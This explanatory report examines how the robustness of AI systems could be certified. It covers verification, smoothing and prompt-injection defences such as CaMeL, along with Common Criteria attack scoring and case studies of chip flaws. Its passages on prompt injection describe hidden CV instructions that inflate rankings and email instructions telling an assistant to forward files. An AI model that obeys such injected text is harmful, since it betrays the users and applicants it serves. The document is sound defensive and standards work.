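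Classifiers trained without regard to provability get well over 90 percent of CIFAR-10 images right, so training for provability sacrifices a lot of accuracy. The certified accuracy figures are also lower limits. In the first two rows, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if every unanswered case were robust, it would reach 74.6 percent and the standard network 72.6 percent. An assessor could not tell from these results which network resists small changes better.

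### What a proof covers, and whether to trust it

A proof of local robustness covers only the image that the verifier examined and small variations of it. ISO/IEC acknowledge as a drawback that the guarantee does not extend even to other images in the same test set. A face-recognition gate takes a new photograph of every traveller, so proofs about test images generally do not cover the images it processes in use.

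Stronger proofs are possible when the inputs have a physical meaning. One VNN-COMP problem set uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has about 13,000 parameters and five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation. Engineers can state the range of each input in advance and ask for a proof that covers every encounter within those ranges, including ones that have never been recorded.

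ISO/IEC 24029-2 has some rules that an auditor could check. Anyone who sets a stability criterion has to define the inputs and outputs it covers. They can use it to compare two networks only if the networks perform the same task and the criterion covers the same inputs and has the same objective for both. The standard does not specify how large ε should be.

Verifiers make mistakes. A claimed proof is harder to check than a claimed counterexample, which can be tested by running the network on it. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 competition, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked the necessary counterexample, while the winner gave one. Talluri mentions a set of test problems that exposed bugs in three established verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that, because of rounding,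 some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another.

The organisers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a certifier could run two independently written verifiers. Verifiers are becoming easier to build. Two developers built vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months using Claude Code, and it had no recorded errors.

### Three thousand tests without a failure

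Statistical methods work on systems of any size, because a tester only has to run the system. Suppose that a tester makes random changes to inputs 3,000 times and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were q, the chance of such a clean result would be

(1 − q)^3,000.

This chance drops to 5 percent when q is just under 0.1 percent. The tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent, provided that the tests are independent and resemble real use. (Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives almost the same answer.)

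The draft of part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes a similar approach, in which an organisation estimates the probability that a change will break the system and compares the estimate with a critical probability it chose beforehand. The draft calls such methods "not sound", meaning that they offer no guarantee, though they can find counterexamples.

This bound is of little use against an attacker, who doesn't choose changes at random. In the earlier example of a classifier that adds up weighted pixel values, an attacker who chose the direction of each tiny change raised the score by 5.9. If the directions are random and the weights are all the same size, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.015.

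If the classifier gets the picture wrong once the score rises by 1, the attacker succeeds at the first attempt. A random change has less than a 1 in 10^900 chance of doing the same, so the tester could run three trillion tests instead of three thousand and never see the failure.

Statistics are more useful when the tester runs actual attacks. In the example of the CV software, hidden instructions raised the applicant's rank in 10 of 500 CVs, or 2 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.0 to 3.6 percent. A provider with a limit of 3 percent would therefore have passed the test without showing that the true rate is below 3 percent. The interval also assumes that the attempts were independent. If the testers used five wordings a hundred times each, the results show little about other wordings.

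A test result applies only to the attack that the testers ran. When Talluri tested leading image classifiers against several kinds of change, their average robustness was 23.5 percentage points higher than their robustness in the worst case, which is what an adaptive attacker would look for.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get a worst-case guarantee from random samples. The method requires a change to the classifier itself:

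1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Let the original classifier label every copy.
3. Return the most common label.
4. Calculate p, a cautious lower estimate of the probability that a noisy copy gets this label.

If p is more than one half, the system's answer stays the same for every input within a distance

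R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The distance is measured in a straight line, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This version of the formula treats all the other labels as a single alternative. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

The guarantee holds because an attacker who moves the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, and the old and new clouds overlap. If the image moves by a distance d, the winning label's share of the votes cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), however badly the original classifier behaves. In the example, a move of 1 could cut the share from 99 percent to 63 percent, which is still a majority. A move of 1.16 could cut it to 50 percent, so the guarantee no longer holds at that distance.

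The argument doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so smoothing works for networks far too large for a verifier. Because p is estimated from a sample, the result has a small chance of being wrong. If about 300 copies all get the same label, we can be 95 percent confident that p is at least 0.99. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image to obtain larger radii with 99.9 percent confidence.

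### What a distance of 1.16 means

For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 1, a guarantee with a radius of 1.16 allows an attacker to change every value by 0.003, which is less than one brightness step. Turning a single black pixel white is a change at a distance of 1.73, which is outside the radius. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each value by 0.5 is at a distance of 17.3, about 15 times the radius. The guarantee does not cover the sticker, though it might not fool the classifier.

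Such distances mean even less for sentences, because inserting "not" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. A VNN-COMP problem set called safeNLP works around this by converting sentences into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It uses generated rewordings of a sentence, each represented by 30 numbers, and the smallest box that contains them all. A verifier can then prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. However, an attacker's rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the larger model that converts sentences into numbers.

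Certified accuracy under smoothing has risen, but the figures are hard to compare because researchers measure distance in different ways. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, at a straight-line distance of 0.5. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods on CIFAR-10, measuring distance as the sum of all the changes to an image.

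| Method | Certified accuracy, total change of 0.5 | Certified accuracy, total change of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method in the comparison (2020) | 69.8% | 29.2% |
| Same method, no noise in training | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| New method (2026) | 86.1% | 81.0% |

A total change of 3 is enough to turn one black pixel white. The result in the middle row is close to what guessing among ten classes would achieve, so developers cannot add smoothing to a finished classifier and expect useful guarantees. The new method's figures should be read with some caution because it calculates how noise passes through a simplified version of the network instead of counting votes. Its guarantees therefore depend on how closely the simplified version matches the real one.

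*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares guarantees with the results of real attacks. The smoothed system's accuracy under attack was higher than its certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to a cautious estimate based on only 200 copies. But the attackers prepared their inputs against a different model, so a stronger attack might narrow the gap.

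### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Some developers assume that attackers will fool the model and restrict what happens next. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user tells an assistant to send Bob the document he asked for in his last email. CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program:

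- The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short list of steps in code: find Bob's email, extract the document's name, fetch the file and send it to Bob.
- The second model reads the email and extracts the name. It has no access to any tools.
- The program, called an interpreter, carries out the steps and records where each piece of data came from. Before an action with consequences, it checks a security policy, such as a rule that files may go only to people who already have access to them.

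If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward every file to a stranger, the second model may well follow it, but it can only return a wrong document name, because the steps were fixed before any model read the email. A wrong name could still select a confidential file, and the policy is meant to stop the interpreter from sending it. The protection comes from conventional code that developers can inspect, so it doesn't depend on how reliably the model ignores hidden instructions.

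Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, which according to Talluri has 97 tasks and 629 injection tests. With its guarantees in force, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks and used nearly three times as much text as an unprotected system, which completed 84 percent. The seven-point loss is modest for an assistant that handles confidential files. The unprotected system also faced no attacker when it scored 84 percent. Talluri reports that another model, GPT-4o, fell from 69 to 45 percent on AgentDojo's tasks when it faced injections.

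Someone still has to write CaMeL's policies, and users who are repeatedly asked for approval learn to click "yes" out of habit. CaMeL also does not stop an attacker from manipulating the content of an answer. This matters for the CV software, because the attacker wants a better score and does not need the model to take any action. Scoring each CV separately would prevent a dishonest applicant from altering other applicants' scores, but it would not guarantee that the dishonest applicant's own score is fair.

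Later designs are meant to keep more of the agent's flexibility. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that labels data by how trustworthy and confidential it is. The agent can plan as it goes because the system hides untrusted text behind placeholders and uses the labels to determine which actions to block.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the right next step depends on what appears there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues have a model write the whole plan in advance, with branches for the screens it might see. The protected agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker who controlled part of the screen could steer an agent into a branch that was permitted but wrong, so the design needed further defences.

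### Which evidence could support a requirement now?

Limits on what a deceived model can do are the most promising basis for a testable requirement. A standard could state, for example, "Text in a CV shall not cause the software to send a message or change another applicant's record." An assessor could inspect the code that enforces this rule, then replace the language model with a program that obeys every injected instruction and check that the rule still holds. The result would not depend on the model's resistance to attack, so updating only the model would not necessarily invalidate it.

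A standard could also set requirements for measured attack success rates now, if it specified the attacks, the attacker's knowledge, the number of attempts and the highest acceptable upper confidence limit for the success rate. Two laboratories could then reach the same verdict on a system. The standard would need frequent revision, because a system that passed could still fail against a newer attack.

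Formal proof is ready for a narrow group of systems, mainly small networks with a few inputs that represent physical quantities. An assessor could already check a proof or a smoothing radius for an image classifier, but nobody has shown that the distances involved correspond to attacks such as stickers or patterned glasses. Neither method yet provides a usable requirement for how well a large language model must resist prompt injection.

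## How are other products certified without a complete defence?

Security certificates for other products have never required the product to be unbreakable. Under the Common Criteria, the main international scheme for IT products, evaluators work out how much effort the easiest successful attack takes. The product passes if that effort exceeds the level its maker claims it can withstand. Chips in passports and bank cards are certified this way, though evaluators have missed serious flaws in certified chips for years. Biometric systems can go through a simpler test, in which a laboratory presents fake faces or fingerprints and counts how many the system accepts.

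### A Common Criteria evaluation step by step

Suppose a company wants a certificate for a passport chip.

1. **Target of evaluation.** The company defines exactly what the certificate will cover, such as one chip design with a numbered version of its cryptographic software.
2. **Security target.** The company writes down the threats, its assumptions about how people will use the chip, and the security objectives.
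3. **Requirements.** It turns the objectives into requirements, which ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) divides into two kinds. Functional requirements state what the chip must do, such as encrypt its memory. Assurance requirements state how thoroughly evaluators must examine it.
4. **Independent laboratory.** The company hires a licensed laboratory, which studies the design, the manuals and the development process, and checks that the security functions work as described.
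5. **Vulnerability search.** The evaluators look for weaknesses in published sources and in the company's own documents.
6. **Penetration testing.** They try to exploit what they found and estimate the effort that each working attack takes.
7. **Certificate.** A certification body, usually a government agency, reviews the laboratory's report and decides whether to issue the certificate.

The search has five levels, which ISO/IEC name from "vulnerability survey" to "advanced methodical vulnerability analysis". Certificates give the level as a code, such as AVA_VAN.5 for the highest. Under Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), evaluators at the two lowest levels should know the flaws reported in security bulletins and mailing lists. From level 3 they must also search conference papers and university theses, and at levels 4 and 5 they plan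 in advance how to go through all the design evidence.

A higher level also assumes a stronger attacker. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) does not require evaluators to test attacks that only an attacker stronger than the assumed one could carry out. The Swedish body does ask them to repeat their search of public vulnerability databases if the last search was 30 days or more before the final report.

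### Points for effort

The effort that an attack takes is called its attack potential. Evaluators add up points for five factors, using this table from the Common Criteria method:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to two weeks 2; up to a month 4; up to two months 7; up to three 10; up to four 13; up to five 15; up to six 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
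| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access and how many samples of the product the attack uses up. If the attacker cannot get enough access, the attack does not count as exploitable.

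The total determines which band the attack falls into. The product fails if an attack that works against it scores below the minimum for the level in its security target.

| Points for a working attack | Effort required | Highest level the product can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
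| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

The method includes a worked example in which an attacker guesses another user's PIN at a terminal. The PIN may have as few as four digits, all different, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities. The system forbids the 14 rising and falling sequences, such as 7654, which leaves 5,026. On average the attacker has to try half of these, or 2,513. The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong attempts but resets the count after five minutes, so an attacker can make five attempts every five minutes without locking it. At that rate, the attack takes about 42 hours on average.

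That is between a day and a week, which adds one point. The attacker needs no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment, and nobody controls access to the terminals, so the total is one. However, the example describes the access as "easy", which would add a second point according to the table. A product with this weakness fails at every level.

A harder attack on the passport chip might need an expert (6 points), six weeks (7), design documents that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3), 50 sample chips (4) and specialised laboratory equipment (4). The total is 24, so the chip could pass AVA_VAN.4 but would fail AVA_VAN.5 by one point. A result this close depends partly on judgement, because evaluators may choose values between those in the table and the values are, in the method's words, "not mathematically proven". The method also allows adjustments for particular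 technologies. Smart card makers have made their own, and researchers have proposed some for deep learning.

A certified product may have weaknesses that the evaluators know about. Under the method, evaluators accept these weaknesses, called residual vulnerabilities, if exploiting them takes more effort than the assumed attacker can make. Even at the highest level, a product can keep its certificate when an attack that scores 25 points works against it.

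Descriptions of certificates can omit this qualification. Eurosmart's *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020) says that AVA_VAN.5, the required minimum for chips in identity documents, is key to demonstrating that tampering is "not possible" with state-of-the-art methods, skills and equipment. An evaluation can support the more modest claim that a competent laboratory looked for practical attacks within a limited time and found none below the threshold.

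### The smart card industry's own table

Smart cards have a separate table because an attack on a card often has two stages that take very different amounts of effort. Someone first has to discover how to extract a key, which may take months in a laboratory. If that person publishes instructions, others can repeat the attack with far less effort. The general table gives one score for the whole attack, while the table in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) gives each stage a score and adds the two.

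| Factor | Points for finding the attack | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0–6 | 0–10 |
| Expertise | 0–7 | 0–6 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0–9 | 0–5 |
| Number of samples | 0–3 | 0–6 |
| Equipment | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| Special test samples | 0–9 | – |

Time counts for more in the second stage, where an attack that still takes over a month with full instructions earns 8 points, compared with 5 for a month spent discovering it. The score bands also differ. A card counts as resistant to attackers with high attack potential only if every working attack scores at least 31, and a working attack that scores 15 or less leaves the card with no rating.

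The last factor in the table covers versions of the chip that make testing easier. The maker may give the laboratory a card with some protections switched off, or one whose secret key the evaluators already know, which lets them find weak spots much faster before attacking the real card. To keep the score fair, the evaluators calculate it once as if they had no such sample and once with it, adding points in the second case according to how closely the maker guards the sample. The lower total normally counts.

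ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip. If evaluators recover only part of a key in that time, they can estimate how long it would take to recover the rest. The maker can challenge the score, and if the maker and evaluators cannot agree, the certification body decides.

Card makers, laboratories and certification bodies write the table together and revise it as the market changes and attacks become cheaper. Equipment that costs up to €10,000 currently counts as standard, and anything above €200,000 counts as bespoke. The same groups maintain a catalogue of attacks that every evaluation has to consider, such as cutting into the chip, disturbing its power supply, or measuring its electromagnetic signals. The public version only outlines these attacks, and certification bodies hold the details.

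Under another rule, the months spent inventing a new attack count towards its score only until a date set by the certification body. After that, the same attack scores lower, and a card that passed before might fail a new evaluation.

The EU's table follows an older document already used by the industry, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). The EU version has been revised several times since October 2022, and ENISA lists the latest, dated December 2025, as the one that applies. Larger devices with protective casings, which ENISA calls security boxes, have separate scoring rules. A draft European standard, *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), would use the moderate and high levels for smart card platforms under the Cyber Resilience Act.

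### Testing face and fingerprint recognition with fakes

Biometric testing is the nearest precedent for AI, because the product under test is often a machine learning system. An impostor might hold a photograph up to an airport gate's camera or press a silicone fingerprint onto a sensor. ISO/IEC 30107-3 calls this a presentation attack and sets out how to test how well a system detects it.

Testers sort the fakes into kinds, such as printed photographs, videos on a screen and latex masks. For each kind they calculate the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER):

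APCER = fakes that the system classifies as genuine / fakes presented.

If a gate accepts 3 of 150 masks, its APCER for masks is 2 percent. Testers report a separate figure for each kind of attack because a combined figure could hide poor results on masks behind good results on photographs. They also measure how often the system rejects real people, since a gate that rejected everyone would have an APCER of zero.

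ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not set a pass mark, so laboratories and certification schemes choose their own. The American laboratory iBeta tries six kinds of cheap fake at its first level, 150 times each, and a system passes if it rejects all 900. At the second level the fakes are more elaborate and cost more to make. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for sign-in technology, was more lenient in its first biometric requirements, from 2018. It used a related measure, which counts a fake as successful only if the system also matches it to the person being impersonated, and allowed each kind of fake to succeed up to 20 percent of the time. It has since tightened the limit. Two products can therefore both have been tested under the standard with very different results.

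A system that rejects all 150 fakes of one kind could still have a true error rate as high as about 2 percent for that kind (at 95 percent confidence), and a new type of mask might fool it more often. The result also does not cover injection attacks, which ACCS tests separately.

These tests show that a standard can define an error rate for deliberate attacks and let schemes for particular uses set the pass mark. But they are easier to design than chatbot tests, because the attacker's goal hardly varies and every fake has to get past the same sensor.

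### Two flaws in certified chips

Two of the best-known failures involve software by Infineon, one of the largest makers of security chips. The first was ROCA, which Nemec, Sys and colleagues described in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017). Infineon's software generated RSA cryptographic keys, a common type, from prime numbers with a particular structure. An attacker could recognise the structure in the public half of a key and use it to calculate the private half, without physical access to the chip. The attack was affordable for the shorter keys in common use.

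The flaw had been in certified devices since at least 2012 and went unnoticed for about five years. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on roughly 760,000 identity cards in November 2017. Those certificates let citizens sign documents and identify themselves online, and are separate from the chip's security certificate.

The second flaw lasted longer. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, showed how to extract a secret key from a YubiKey, a small device for signing in to online accounts. When the Infineon chip inside signs a message, it picks a new secret number k and calculates

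s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N.

Here d is the secret key, h is a digest of the message, and an attacker can know all the other values except k. Anyone who learns k can therefore solve the equation for d. The time the chip took to calculate k⁻¹ depended slightly on k, and the chip's electromagnetic signals revealed the differences. Infineon had disguised k by multiplying it by a random number, but that number was small enough to find by trying all the possibilities.

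The attacker needs the device for only a few minutes, along with the victim's password if the account requires one. Roche's basic equipment cost about €10,000. He also used an oscilloscope worth about €30,000, though he thought it unnecessary. The calculations afterwards took about 24 hours.

The weakness had gone undetected for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations, nearly all at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. Many of these covered new versions of the same products, so they were not 80 independent searches. One line of chips received seven certificates between 2015 and 2024. Later evaluators may have concentrated on what had changed.

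A rough score under the smart card table suggests that EUCLEAK was well within the range of attacks that a product certified at the highest level should resist. Finding the attack took more than a month (5 points), an expert (5) and specialised equipment (3). Roche also practised on a similar card that anyone could buy and program, which might add 2. Repeating the attack takes about a day (3), a proficient attacker (2) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 24, and stricter assumptions about time and expertise would raise it to about 28, still below the threshold of 31. The problem was therefore probably that evaluators can score an attack only after someone has thought of it, rather than the scoring itself.

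Roche reported the flaw to Infineon and the German and French certification authorities in April 2024 and published it in September. Yubico switched new YubiKeys to its own cryptographic software in May, but owners cannot update the software on older ones. Infineon had a working fix by late July. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products certified by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security apparently had the flaw and needed recertification, because they met the criteria only with updated software. A client later asked the security company NCC Group to reproduce the attack, according to Kondziela's *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (2025).

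Roche still advises people to keep using the affected devices, because their main purpose is to stop criminals who steal passwords remotely, and EUCLEAK requires an attacker to take the device and open it. He declined Infineon's offer to let him check its fix, because the evaluation laboratories can see the source code and he could not.

### Who chooses the laboratory?

*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) puts much of the blame for weak evaluations on incentives. The maker of a product chooses and pays the laboratory that evaluates it, and will prefer one that works quickly and asks few questions. Under an earlier American scheme, the National Security Agency evaluated products itself.

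The Common Criteria scheme has safeguards against this. A government body reviews the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate and can withdraw the laboratory's licence for poor work, and the certification reports are public. Murdoch and colleagues acknowledged these safeguards but knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence. Laboratories with high standards had complained to them about losing business.

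Critics of the Common Criteria scheme cite the Ingenico i3300, a payment terminal that was supposed to resist devices that record customers' PINs. It had a compartment at the back where a criminal could hide such a device. The criminal only had to cut a small hole and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried unencrypted PINs and card details. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government body had reviewed the result. The British banks' association called such terminals "Common Criteria evaluated", which is easy to confuse with "certified". The case supports the scheme's defenders as much as its critics, because government review is one of the scheme's safeguards and this terminal had not been through it.

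In another case the evaluation covered too little. IBM's 4758, a device that banks used to protect cryptographic keys, was certified to the highest level of an American standard, FIPS 140. Its casing could detect drilling, X-rays and changes in temperature. The certificate did not cover the IBM software that controlled how bank staff could use the keys, and a flaw in that software let an attacker extract the keys without touching the casing. The attack required a calculation that took two days in 2001.

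EUCLEAK is weaker evidence about incentives, because a laboratory with about three months to evaluate a whole chip could miss the same flaw even if a government paid for the work. Roche worked on the attack over two years, with long pauses, and could follow one suspicious signal as far as he liked.

Murdoch and colleagues also argue that after a product's design is certified, someone should check the product again where a customer has installed it, because a secure device can be part of an insecure system. They recommend a new certification whenever criminals acquire a new capability, instead of waiting for the old certificate to expire. Certificates for payment terminals did expire, but usually after the manufacturer had stopped selling the model.

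## What is missing before AI systems can be certified the same way?

A Common Criteria laboratory could accept an AI product for evaluation today, but it would have no agreed way to score an attack on a model, decide how many successful attacks are too many, or keep the certificate meaningful once the developer retrains the model. Two SC 27 projects would fill part of this gap, but both were at an early drafting stage in mid-2026. Neither yet specifies what to do when AI tools make a certified product much easier to attack even though the product has not changed.

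### The SC 27 projects

Working group 3 of SC 27 (WG 3) maintains the Common Criteria. In April 2024 it opened a preliminary work item, PWI 25240, to study how evaluators could apply the Common Criteria to AI. *Liaison Statement* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, 2026) calls this item an incubator, and two full projects have come out of it. Another preliminary item, PWI 25543, deals with products that do not fit the usual idea of a target of evaluation.

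| Project | Subject | Start | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25959 | Table for scoring attacks on deep learning image recognition | 2025 | Working draft, with a new version due in June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 26160 | Common Criteria requirements and evaluators' notes for AI | February 2026 | First working draft due in June 2026 |
| PWI 25240 | Evaluation of AI-based technology | April 2024 | Preliminary, continuing |
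| PWI 25543 | What can count as a target of evaluation | – | Preliminary, extended by six months in March 2026 |

When WG 3 met in Nuremberg in March 2026, ISO/IEC 25959 was a working draft and ISO/IEC 26160 had no draft yet. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026) asked the editors to deliver both texts by 12 June and gave experts until 31 July to comment. In June, ISO still listed 25959 at the preparatory stage. On a 36-month schedule, the longest that ISO committees normally plan, the two standards would come out in late 2028 and early 2029. However, SC 27 took about a year longer than that on ISO/IEC 27090.

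Work on ISO/IEC 26160 began on 3 February 2026, according to DIN's *Enhancing the ISO/IEC 15408 series and ISO/IEC 18045*. ISO says the document will add AI-specific notes to the assurance requirements, which state how thoroughly evaluators must examine a product, and to the work units, which are the individual steps of the evaluation method. Under such a note, evaluators of a spam filter might check where its training data came from when they examine how the company developed it. The project will also consider a new class of functional requirements for AI. Without such a class, a company that wants to claim resistance to data poisoning has to word the requirement itself, so two certificates may use similar words for quite different requirements.

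In a parallel effort, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, set up a working group with French evaluation laboratories in 2025, according to *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026), the summary of a talk at the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome. The group has extended the Common Criteria to products that contain an AI model and wants international approval for the extension. Its methods do not target any particular use or evaluation level, so others will probably have to set the pass marks.

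### Too many papers to read

The first argument for ISO/IEC 25959 is the workload of Common Criteria evaluators, who have to search public sources for attacks that might work on the product. According to BSI's *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, which reproduces the project's proposal, about 2,750 research papers from 2022 to 2024 had "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. Another 613 had "poisoning attacks" and 568 had "deep learning privacy".

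An evaluator who spent ten minutes on each of the 2,750 papers would need about 458 hours, or more than 11 working weeks. Some evaluations at the lower levels are supposed to take only a few months. The evaluator could skip many of the papers, such as those on voice recognition when the product is a camera, but would still have a lot to read.

The comparison with buffer overflows somewhat exaggerates the difference, because researchers report most software flaws in databases, not in papers. *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, by Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, counts about 40,700 new entries in the main public list of vulnerabilities in 2024. But each entry describes an identified flaw and has a severity score, so an evaluator can search and sort them. A paper on adversarial attacks may describe a method that works on many models, and the evaluator has to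 find out whether it works on the product under evaluation.

Under the proposal, evaluators would filter the papers by attack potential, a points score for the effort an attack takes. If a product only has to resist weak attackers, evaluators could set aside every paper whose attack needs a strong attacker. According to the proposal, the general scoring table prevents this because it contains nothing specific to deep learning and has four levels of attacker, while the EU Cybersecurity Act has three levels of assurance (basic, substantial and high). Smart card makers solved a similar problem with their own table, and the proposal calls for one for image recognition.

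The new table would keep the five factors but describe them in terms used in the research. These include whether the attacker knows the model's internals ("white box") or can only send it inputs ("black box"), how much computing time and how many queries the attack needs, and whether a person would notice the altered image. Researchers could then state an attack's score in the paper that describes it, so other laboratories would not need to work it out again.

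### The checkout and the car

BSI gives three cases to show how the filter would work. For a low-risk product, such as image recognition for personal use, evaluators would consider only attackers who know little or nothing about the model. They would leave out attacks that require the attacker to train a model, which excludes much of the literature.

The second case is an automated checkout that recognises drinks and other goods by camera. A thief might put a patterned sticker on an expensive item to make the checkout mistake it for a cheaper one. The evaluators would concentrate on physical attacks demonstrated in the real world. They would spend little time on attacks that change a digital image directly, since a customer controls what the camera sees but not the data it sends.

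The third case is a system that recognises objects for a self-driving car, where a mistake could kill someone. The evaluators would assume an attacker with full knowledge of the training data, the model and its defences, and would look for attacks that have already broken the same or similar defences. They would also try to make promising digital attacks work on a real road, where light and camera angles change.

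This is a sensible way to divide up the work, but some of the filters may not last. The checkout's evaluators would have set aside a paper whose attack had been demonstrated only on a computer, yet carrying out that attack in the physical world may need only a printer and some time. The gap between little knowledge and full knowledge is also smaller than it looks. If the checkout's maker started from a free image model, anyone can download and study that model, so much of the "white box" knowledge would be public and score zero. Attacks prepared on one model also often work on another.

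The filter for low-risk products assumes that an attacker without expertise cannot train a model. Common Criteria's own method contains a warning against relying on such assumptions. According to that warning, weaker attackers usually get less out of sophisticated equipment, but not when other people have created easy-to-use attack tools and distributed them freely.

### How an AI tool changes the score

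A hypothetical attack on the checkout shows how much a tool can matter. Suppose an expert needs two months to design a sticker that makes the checkout identify whisky as lemonade. The expert uses documents that the maker shares with shops under a confidentiality agreement, needs access to a checkout for a couple of weeks, and works with an ordinary computer and printer. Later, an AI tool lets someone who is proficient but not an expert do the same in a week. The points below follow the 2022 edition of the method.

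| Factor | Expert without the tool | Proficient person with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two months: 7 | One week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 20 (High) | 11 (Enhanced-Basic) |

With a score of 20, the checkout could pass AVA_VAN.4, the second-highest level of vulnerability analysis, but with a score of 11 it could pass only AVA_VAN.2. Under the mapping that Malacario and colleagues give for the EU's Common Criteria scheme, this lowers its assurance from "high" to "substantial", even though the maker has not changed the code and nobody has found a new weakness in the checkout.

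The new score also depends on how evaluators rate the tool's computing power and the attacker's access to the checkout, and they could reasonably disagree about both. Common Criteria's method counts hundreds of linked PCs as specialised equipment, which adds 4 points. If the AI tool needs that much computing power, the total rises to 15, which is Moderate. If the attacker can let the tool practise on a copy and needs the real checkout for less than a day, access counts as "easy", the total falls to 8, and the checkout fails at every level.

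Under the method, evaluators should treat time, skill and equipment as partly interchangeable and use the least demanding combination, so an evaluator who knows of a suitable AI tool should already take it into account. But the method does not specify whether an AI agent counts as expertise, equipment or time saved. O’Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, lists agentic AI as a "new topic" under the time an attack takes. GlobalPlatform is an industry body for secure chips and software, and O’Donoghue chairs its group of attack experts. ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the summary of a panel at the Rome conference, also lists the calculation of attack potential among the things AI is reshaping.

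Experiments from 2026 support the direction of the change but don't establish its size. Google DeepMind's stronger AI attacker succeeded in far more scenarios than its weaker one with the same number of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-Red found more working attacks than human participants had. Neither team measured how long people of a given skill would have taken with and without its tool, which an evaluator would need to know to assign the points. The nine-point drop in the checkout example is therefore only an illustration.

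A scheme could partly address the problem by stating on the certificate which AI tools the evaluators assumed and on what date. The smart card industry already revises its table as equipment gets cheaper. AI tools improve much faster than laboratory equipment, so an AI table would need revising more often, perhaps several times within the life of one certificate.

### A model that does not stay the same

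A Common Criteria certificate usually lasts five years, but it covers only one version of the product in one configuration. Malacario and colleagues explain that any change, even a security patch, formally affects the certificate. The EU scheme can extend a certificate to later versions through a process called assurance continuity, which involves the maker, the laboratory and the certification body. Malacario and colleagues describe this process as onerous even for ordinary products.

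AI systems are harder to keep certified after an update than ordinary software, for two reasons. First, a patch to ordinary software changes a known part of the code, and evaluators can concentrate on that part. Retraining can change a model's behaviour on any input, including inputs unrelated to the reason for retraining, so evaluators cannot easily tell which tests they can skip. Second, many products use a model that runs on another company's computers. If the CV-ranking company sends its CVs to such a model, the model's owner may update it overnight, and the version named on the certificate will no longer exist.

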